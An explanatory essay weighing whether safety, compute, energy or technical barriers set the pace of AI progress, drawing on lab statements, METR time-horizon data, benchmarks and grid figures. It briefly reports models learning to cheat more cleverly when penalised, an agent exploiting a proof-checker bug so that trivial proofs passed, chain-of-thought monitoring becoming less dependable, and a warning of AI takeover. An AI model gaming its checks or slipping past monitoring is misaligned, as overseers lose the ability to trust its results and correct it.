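# Is safety the main limit on AI progress?

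## What does it mean to say that safety limits AI progress?

Accounts of what sets the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually list computing power, data, money and research ideas. In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, added safety to the list and put it near the top. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in an Axios interview of 3 September, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he suspected the company would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website, that he expected general AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

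Both men were talking about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability means what a model can do when it tries, whether or not people outside the company can use it. Alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations unlike its training. Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning and actions for signs of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less dependable.

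Altman was talking about how fast OpenAI can make its models safe, while Pachocki was talking about how sure anyone can be that they are safe. A perfectly well-behaved model might still go unreleased because nobody can show that it is safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls these abilities safety progress (developing new capability safely) and risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is). It adds a third, capability restraint, which is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint is easy to overlook, but unlike a shortage of chips, which slows a company whatever it wants, a shortage of safety slows it only if somebody decides to wait.

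In a stronger form of the claim, energy is the only technical barrier in sight, so safety is the only other thing left to hold AI back. This version is best read as a combination of remarks by several people at OpenAI. Pachocki is confident that more computing power keeps producing more intelligence. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described safety, security and alignment as "becoming almost the bottleneck to development" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The exception for energy goes back to an older remark of Altman's about AI's need for power, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reprinted: "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." But Brockman seems to describe a second bottleneck in the same interview, where he said "we're so compute bottlenecked" and gave that as one reason why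 OpenAI had to drop products such as its video generator, Sora.

### Does, will and ought

The claim that safety limits AI progress can mean that safety sets the pace of AI now, that it will, or that it should, and people easily confuse the three. Each needs different evidence. To test the first, one can look for delays and ask what caused them. The second is a forecast, which depends on what happens to chips, energy and research as much as on safety. The third is a judgement about risk, which could be correct even if no company ever slowed down.

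Altman and Pachocki are making forecasts, as their phrases "from here on" and "increasingly" show. Brockman comes closest to describing the present, though he hedges with "becoming" and "almost". The same people also say that safety ought to limit progress, sometimes within a few lines of the forecast. Pachocki wrote that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and near the end of the essay he says that he both expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns. Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected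 the idea, saying "We can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

People who want to limit AI progress don't all want the same kind of limit. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, and Altman and Brockman published their own statement. Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) interprets Amodei as worried mainly about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman as worried mainly about how much smarter than people it becomes. That seems right. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable "superintelligence" gets relative to people, and raising the limits as confidence in safety rises. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had proposed a measurable version of this kind of limit, described in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as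 AI Safety Metric* (2026). He wanted developers to agree on levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, that none of them would pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Safety could act as a speed limit, which slows progress from the start, or as a ceiling, which has no effect until models reach it and then stops progress until safety work catches up. Finding little sign that safety is holding AI back today therefore doesn't refute the prediction that progress will hit a ceiling in two years.

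### What exactly slows down

A developer can slow the training of a new model, its use inside the company, or its release to the public. These are different decisions in practice, and Amodei's essay of 30 November contains an example of each of the first two. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic put off the pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. This promise is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and it does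 not delay training or release. Amodei noted that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed earlier in the essay.

When Altman gave Axios his forecast, Axios understood him to mean that companies like his would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. Pachocki was writing about scaling, which is part of training. If only release slows, outsiders see slower progress, but the company's own best model improves as fast as before and may already be helping to build the next one. Conversely, Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now. "AI progress," in the sense of the useful things people do with AI, might then continue for years on existing models.

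*AI #132 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, 2025) paraphrases a 2025 prediction by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that depends on this distinction. Brundage expected the gaps between AI systems to come less from big differences in the core models than from whose versions have safety restrictions and how much computing power and supporting software each version may use while it works. He reasoned that a company has no good reason to build one model for itself and a totally different one for its customers. Mowshowitz found this plausible but could "also see it going the other way". For example, a company that finds its best model too dangerous to sell may still want it for research.

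The part about computing and software has since gained some theoretical support. Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a growing share of capability comes from outside the base model, through more computing at the time of use, better scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work) and access to restricted assets. If they are right, a safety decision made when a model finishes training does not settle what the model can do six months later with ten times the computing behind each answer. The part about safety restrictions implies something narrower than the September forecasts. If Brundage is right, safety determines how far the public version lags behind the internal one but need not slow the internal one at all.

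### Binding constraints and slack

Economists and engineers call the limit that sets the pace a binding constraint: loosening it speeds progress, while loosening any other limit does not. An example with invented numbers makes the idea exact. Suppose a developer's computing power allows 10 units of progress a year, and its safety clearance (the amount of new capability that its tests and rules permit it to take on) allows 6. Suppose also that every unit of progress takes one unit of each. Then progress is the smaller of the two numbers:

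progress = min(10, 6) = 6

Adding a unit of computing leaves progress at min(11, 6) = 6, while adding a unit of clearance raises it to min(10, 7) = 7, so safety is the binding limit. Four units of computing go unused, and this unused input is called slack. Once clearance reaches 10, computing becomes the limit, so even perfect safety would raise progress only from 6 to 10.

Real inputs are rarely so rigid. A developer with spare chips can spend them on safety by running more tests or training models to watch other models, and Brockman said of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Suppose each unit of computing that moves to safety work yields half a unit of clearance. If the developer moves *x* units, then

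progress = min(10 − *x*, 6 + *x*/2)

The best choice makes the two terms equal, at *x* = 8/3 (about 2.67). Progress is then about 7.33. Another unit of computing would now raise progress by a third of a unit, and another unit of clearance would raise it by two thirds.

| | Progress | With one more unit of computing | With one more unit of clearance | Computing not used for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
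| Computing cannot replace clearance | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 units, idle |
| Two units of computing buy one of clearance | 7.33 | 7.67 | 8 | 2.67 units, at work on safety |

In the lower row, both inputs limit progress, and safety is the tighter limit by a factor of two. Someone who says "safety is the bottleneck" and someone who says "we need more chips" can therefore be describing the same company accurately.

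The example also suggests a test: when one limit holds back progress, there should be spare capacity in the others. If safety limits training, chips should be ready for a large training run while the run waits for safety clearance. If safety limits release, there should be finished models that customers want but can't use. If computing power is the limit instead, projects that nobody considers dangerous should be delayed or cancelled for lack of chips. Sora looks like one of these projects.

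The test can mislead in several ways. Chips freed by a training pause can be used to serve customers, so an observer may see no idle machines even though safety is holding training back. The slack is then computing used for its second-best purpose. No chips are idle in the lower row of the table either, where the sign of safety's effect is the share of computing used for safety work. Slack in computing also doesn't prove that safety is the cause, since weak demand or a shortage of good research ideas would free chips too. The test therefore has to be applied to each stage separately, checking each time what the developer was waiting for. This may also reconcile Brockman's two remarks. Computing could limit how many products OpenAI can run while safety limits how soon it can build the next model, though he did not explain them that way.

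### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for expecting safety to set the pace looks like this:

1. Capability keeps rising as developers invest more.
2. Nobody foresees a technical barrier that further investment would fail to overcome.
3. Developers can expand the physical inputs, such as chips, data centres and power.
4. Safety is not yet good enough for the next steps in capability.
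5. Developers will not take those steps until it is.

If all five hold, safety will set the pace. Different evidence would sink each of them.

Much of the evidence for rising capability comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's log-perplexity, where lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects another jump between 0.68 and 0.7. OpenAI took these measurements on its own internal code, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, according to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*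 (Christiano, 2026). A series of larger, more expensive models that brought little improvement would refute the premise, but a lack of progress during a safety pause would not.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues) found four possible barriers: as of September 2025, AI systems were weak on certain types of task, insufficiently reliable, insufficiently adaptable and poor at original insight. It also found that more computing had driven much of the progress on these weaknesses up to then. Any of the four would become a barrier if it persisted while computing grew several times over. The mathematics results are evidence that poor original insight will not be a lasting barrier, at least in a field where a proof can settle the matter. Even if nobody foresees a barrier, that is weak evidence against one, because developers cannot reliably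 predict what their next model will do. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI.

The strong form of the claim makes an exception for energy, which in effect admits that the premise about physical inputs might fail for power. OpenAI is planning on the assumption that it will not fail soon. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year, compared with 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025. Data centres left unfinished because they lack chips or a grid connection would be evidence against the premise.

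But the premise covers only things that one can buy and build, which leaves out a serious rival limit. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who debated him there, asked whether training on games, code and other simulations might carry over well enough to make this unnecessary. If Narayanan is right, safety might still limit how fast models are made but have little effect on how fast AI changes people's work.

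OpenAI's leaders support the premise that safety is not yet good enough. Altman told Fortune, "We have not solved alignment," and added that he believed no lab had, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Christiano says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A monitoring method that kept working on stronger models, and that outside testers accepted, would be strong evidence against the premise. One could also reject it by arguing that the danger is small and today's safety is already sufficient. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing for powerful products. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports this suspicion but concludes that the warnings are rising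 in line with the risk.

The remaining premise, that developers will wait, is the weakest of the five. Altman said in the same interview that he would be happy to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest" and still make it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own as needed, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that such statements are backed by action. Rodriguez recounts, however, that safety testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She adds that since 2025 the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

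The Astra release does not obviously refute the premise, because uncertainty among testers is not the same as a failure to meet OpenAI's own standard. But OpenAI sets that standard, which makes safety clearance different from other constraints. In the worked example, a developer with clearance for 6 units of progress can reach 8 through better research, or almost immediately by lowering its standard. It has no similarly quick way to get more chips. The premise would be clearly refuted if a developer went ahead with training or release after its own tests had found a model unsafe. Repeated loosening of the tests would be nearly as strong evidence against it, and much harder for outsiders to detect.

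The "ought" claim does not depend on this premise. If anything, it matters more where the premise is false, since a company that was certain to stop on its own would not need to be told to. Pachocki's essay fits that reading. He wants safety bars that are mandatory across the industry and enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, draws the opposite conclusion. Hindustan Times reports him as saying that the laboratories can slow down without anyone's approval if they want to, and he regards their appeals to government as requests for protection from competitors.

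## Is there a technical barrier in sight?

OpenAI's leaders are confident that further investment will keep paying off, and most published measurements of capability support that view. Data on how AI performs in real research are less encouraging.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measure of progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI model six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

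chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the longest horizon rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes within a year. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold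 at the old rate. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. Its original tasks ranged only from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, a few failures or badly written tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks would help, but Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and check. METR's well-known graph therefore can't show whether AI progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

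### An index and two hard tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. It combines more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). Epoch uses a statistical technique to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind review (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls this technique benchmark stitching.

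On this scale GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI is about to improve itself explosively, applies a rule of thumb from Epoch to several models. The rule is that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the 17-point gain means the horizon grew by a factor of 2^(17/5), or about 10, in 13 months. This is close to the rate on METR's own chart, but it doesn't independently confirm that rate, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on earlier models.

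Scores on two difficult benchmarks have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 gives players small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

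Results like these show that whatever kept models near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March wasn't a lasting limit of the technology. But a test that models have nearly completed can't reveal a slowdown, because it has no harder questions.

### A search for bottlenecks inside Anthropic

METR made the most direct search for a technical barrier. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw figures on training and computing, as well as the results of unreleased models. METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

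It also found that progress since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

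This is the best evidence available for the claim that nothing technical stands in the way, but outsiders can hardly check it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of various bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR itself was not confident about the bottlenecks, since its view of them had changed several times as it learned more.

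The acceleration has other possible explanations. METR cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending explains much of the gain. The choice of index matters too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. METR's finding makes a technical stall at Anthropic in 2027 look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about later years.

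### The case that progress is slower than it looks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% bar because a worker who succeeds half the time is not much use. A model's horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula above gives a *β* of about 0.58. With that value, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

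But the 80% horizon is growing too. Naam reports an estimate of about three hours for Mythos Preview, and METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% success rates. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons were about 3.4 doublings apart. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a model that can do a task half the time is followed roughly 12 months later by one that can do it 80% of the time. Unreliability on this scale makes AI less useful at any given time but doesn't stop its progress.

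Naam's own evidence is harder to rebut because it comes from real work. OpenAI published data on how often its models completed internal research tasks without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would need. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86% of the time. Naam estimated the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and July was no better than the period's average. Benchmarks implied a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same year.

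In November, OpenAI published a longer series with an updated method. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, Naam now put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. For similar data from Google, he put it at about nine minutes. He no longer described the trend as flat. OpenAI's horizon had grown from June to October, though far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

Naam calculates that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's real one. Part of this gap comes from how METR defines a task's length. It times people who have never seen the project before, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A factor of ten would leave a roughly threefold gap to be explained by the messiness of real work.

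The slow growth is a bigger problem for the premise, because a constant difference in how people measure tasks would not change the growth rate. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's staff give models harder 15-minute jobs as the models improve, whereas a benchmark's tasks stay fixed. If so, the series understates progress. Otherwise, benchmark gains are carrying over poorly to the work that is supposed to speed up AI.

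Sceptics also doubt that recursive self-improvement will make up for slow progress elsewhere. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified example shows what this means. Suppose one unit of progress speeds up research enough to yield another 0.2 units, a fifth of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Those 0.2 units yield 0.04 more, and so on:

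1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The loop adds a quarter to progress and then fades. At a return of 1 or more, total progress would grow without limit. In July 2026, METR presented a paper modelling whether the feedback could become self-sustaining, with commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham. In September, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the loops were too weak for that. Garicano and Imas reach a related conclusion by looking at spending. As Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work, each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

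These arguments count against an explosion, but they do not show that progress will stop. A company could run into safety problems under steady progress too.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, would slow. Developers could expand it very quickly when it took a small share of computing, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which use reinforcement learning heavily, have begun to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. If the argument is right, the slowdown should be close, but METR saw no sign of it at Anthropic by the end of October.

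### Why some skills may lag behind

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can judge the answer, for example by running a program's tests or checking a formal proof line by line. Naam calls such fields highly verifiable because a machine can generate endless practice problems and mark the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects narrow superintelligence in these fields and thinks it already exists in games and parts of mathematics.

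When someone manages a team or chooses a research question, the result may take months to appear, and experts may disagree about whether it was good. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most skills the data an AI would need to practise on do not exist. Learning more from each example wouldn't help in that case, and neither would simulations, partly because AI researchers could not judge success at a task they did not yet understand.

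METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But it also found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, although the horizons differed widely. That comparison covers only fields with scores METR could use, so it leaves out the skills that are hardest to measure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting.

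Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models suddenly became good at, because persistence can uncover many easy improvements that people have missed. That description fits writing faster training code well, but it fits less well for deciding which expensive experiment should get next month's computing power.

The same reasoning partly supports the September forecasts. Few things in the field are harder to score than whether a model is aligned in situations its developers never tested. Capabilities that can be scored automatically could therefore advance faster than safety, even if both were well funded. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a pattern consistent with this, in which alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not fast enough for the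 higher stakes that came with their use.

### Barriers that researchers can already name

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that might slow progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), along with something that could counter each. AGI means AI at about the human level across most cognitive work, and ASI means AI more capable than large organisations of people.

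| Possible bottleneck | How it might slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | Synthetic data, simulations, practice by AI agents |
| Money and physical resources | Investment, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's kind of system cannot reach human level | New components or a new kind of system |
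| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning by interaction, large groups of models |
| Evaluation | Tests cannot keep up with superhuman systems | AI that helps to create tests and judge answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, backlash or regulation lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

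On data, they note that training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, but that a developer can use extra computing to find better answers and then train the next model on those. They expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it, at least if developers can scale up simulation and practice as fast as computing. As evidence that research is getting harder, they cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI systems that do research would be much easier to multiply than human researchers. If effective computing (computing power combined with gains in efficiency) keeps growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many of these systems at the same cost after about 15 months.

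The abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI can't form fundamentally new concepts, is a more fundamental objection. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, and they think it highly improbable that it would develop general relativity. On this view, rapid gains on benchmarks come from mastering fields whose concepts people have already worked out. New mathematical proofs don't settle the matter, since they may use existing concepts in new ways. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, also denies that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. If either objection is right, AI might still become extremely useful, but progress towards ASI could slow to the pace of physical experiments or require a different kind of system.

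The evaluation problem is both a technical barrier and a safety problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A developer who cannot tell a real proof from one that exploits a bug in the checker will reward the wrong behaviour in training and have little reason to trust the resulting model.

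Most of the review sets safety aside by assuming that researchers will solve alignment well enough. In its research agenda, however, Genewein and colleagues say that alignment difficulties may directly limit capability, because nobody can make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. This complicates the strong claim that safety and energy are the only limits left. Some safety problems are technical barriers that a developer might have to solve to make progress, even if it didn't care about harm.

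Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know how large any of these bottlenecks will be. They write that development might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, or might equally run into natural limits by then. With low confidence, they think AI is more likely to stall before AGI, or to pass fairly smoothly into weak ASI, than to stop exactly at the human level. Researchers see several possible barriers and disagree about whether any of them will stop progress, so it is misleading to say that nobody sees one.

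### From "none foreseen" to "none exists"

Predictions that AI progress would hit a wall have a poor record so far. In December 2025, Transformer noted that much of the year's discussion had been about whether progress was slowing, while METR's best time horizon rose fourfold. The optimists' record is mixed. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Amodei's deadline had not arrived by the end of 2026. The same piece described AI as having neither gone to the moon nor hit a wall.

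Forecasts of AI progress in 2026 have been wrong in both directions. Whether progress has kept pace with *AI 2027*, the most detailed forecast of fast progress, depends on the measure. The scenario implied an 80% horizon of around 11 hours by July 2026. Astra's ECI score, only two months later, converts to about the same figure, but on OpenAI's actual research tasks the horizon was about 15 minutes. Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up in AI research has run several months ahead of the scenario. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about 2.

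Past data cannot settle the question, however smooth they are. Progress with a ceiling often follows a logistic curve:

*y* = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the time at which progress is halfway to it. Long before *t*₀, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later does not visibly change the early part. METR says that it has seen no slowing in its own chart, and that small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of a ceiling.

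Seeing no technical barrier is less reassuring if barriers are hard to see in advance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a technical barrier will stop progress within two years. If 80% of such barriers gave early warning and there were no false alarms, seeing no warning would reduce the chance to about 8%. If only 20% gave warning, the chance would still be about 26%. People can foresee a shortage of training data by counting the text that remains. An inability to form new concepts might become apparent only when a very expensive model performed worse than its makers expected. METR's search is therefore stronger evidence against shortages over the next year than against a conceptual limit.

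### How far apart the forecasts are

Experts' forecasts of when AI will reach its next major milestones differ by two decades or more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz recounts that Christiano, after METR's report, warned of a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody acts to slow progress.

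Other forecasts are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates are later than the forecasts for 2027 partly because they are for a different milestone. An AI could automate research on AI while still being worse than a good lawyer or manager at the parts of their jobs that are hard to score.

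## Are energy, chips or slow adoption tighter limits than safety?

The strong form of the claim makes an exception for energy but leaves out two other possible limits. Chips are also scarce, especially the memory chips that AI processors depend on, and the organisations expected to use AI change slowly.

### From electricity to capability

A data centre takes high-voltage power from the grid or from its own generators, lowers the voltage, and divides the power between its servers and the equipment that cools them. The processors do arithmetic, and memory chips beside them supply the numbers. The computing available for a training run is roughly a product:

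operations = power × share reaching the chips × operations per joule × share of peak speed × time

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a site draws 1 gigawatt (a billion joules a second), 70% of it reaches the chips, and the chips can do a trillion operations per joule but average only 40% of their peak speed. In 100 days the site would do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. These factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total. Slow memory reduces the share of peak speed that chips reach, because processors stand idle until their data arrive.

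A developer can use computing operations to train a larger model, give a model more practice, or let a finished model work longer on each answer. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School calls energy "necessary but not sufficient" for better AI. Jens Förderer of the University of Mannheim Business School argues in the same article that the real limits are data, new model designs and advances in reasoning.

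### Power at the right place and time

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects their use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be only about 3% of the more than 30,000 terawatt-hours the world now generates each year.

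Samila told Live Science that "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time" is scarce. Firm capacity is power that a customer can draw at any hour. Renewable energy makes up nearly half of the power data centres contract to buy, but coal and gas supply close to 60% of what they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Location matters because a wind farm can't supply a data centre in another region without a transmission line between them. A renewable plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some of the largest data centres, but transmission works can take three to five times longer.

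In the United States, demand for power from data centres is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The gap matters less while data centres use a small share of the country's power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts that share at about 4.4% in 2023 and as much as 11.8% in 2030, according to Xinhua's *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026). At a share of 4.4%, growth of 19% adds 0.84% to national demand, which the grid could handle if other demand stayed flat. At 11.8%, the same growth adds 2.2%, which is more than the grid's expansion. Howden expects that shortages could begin to block new data centres at about the same time, around 2030, unless alternative sources provide up to 58% of the power, according to Computertrends' *Datová centra spotřebovávají elektřinu rychleji, než ji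 USA dokážou vyrábět*.

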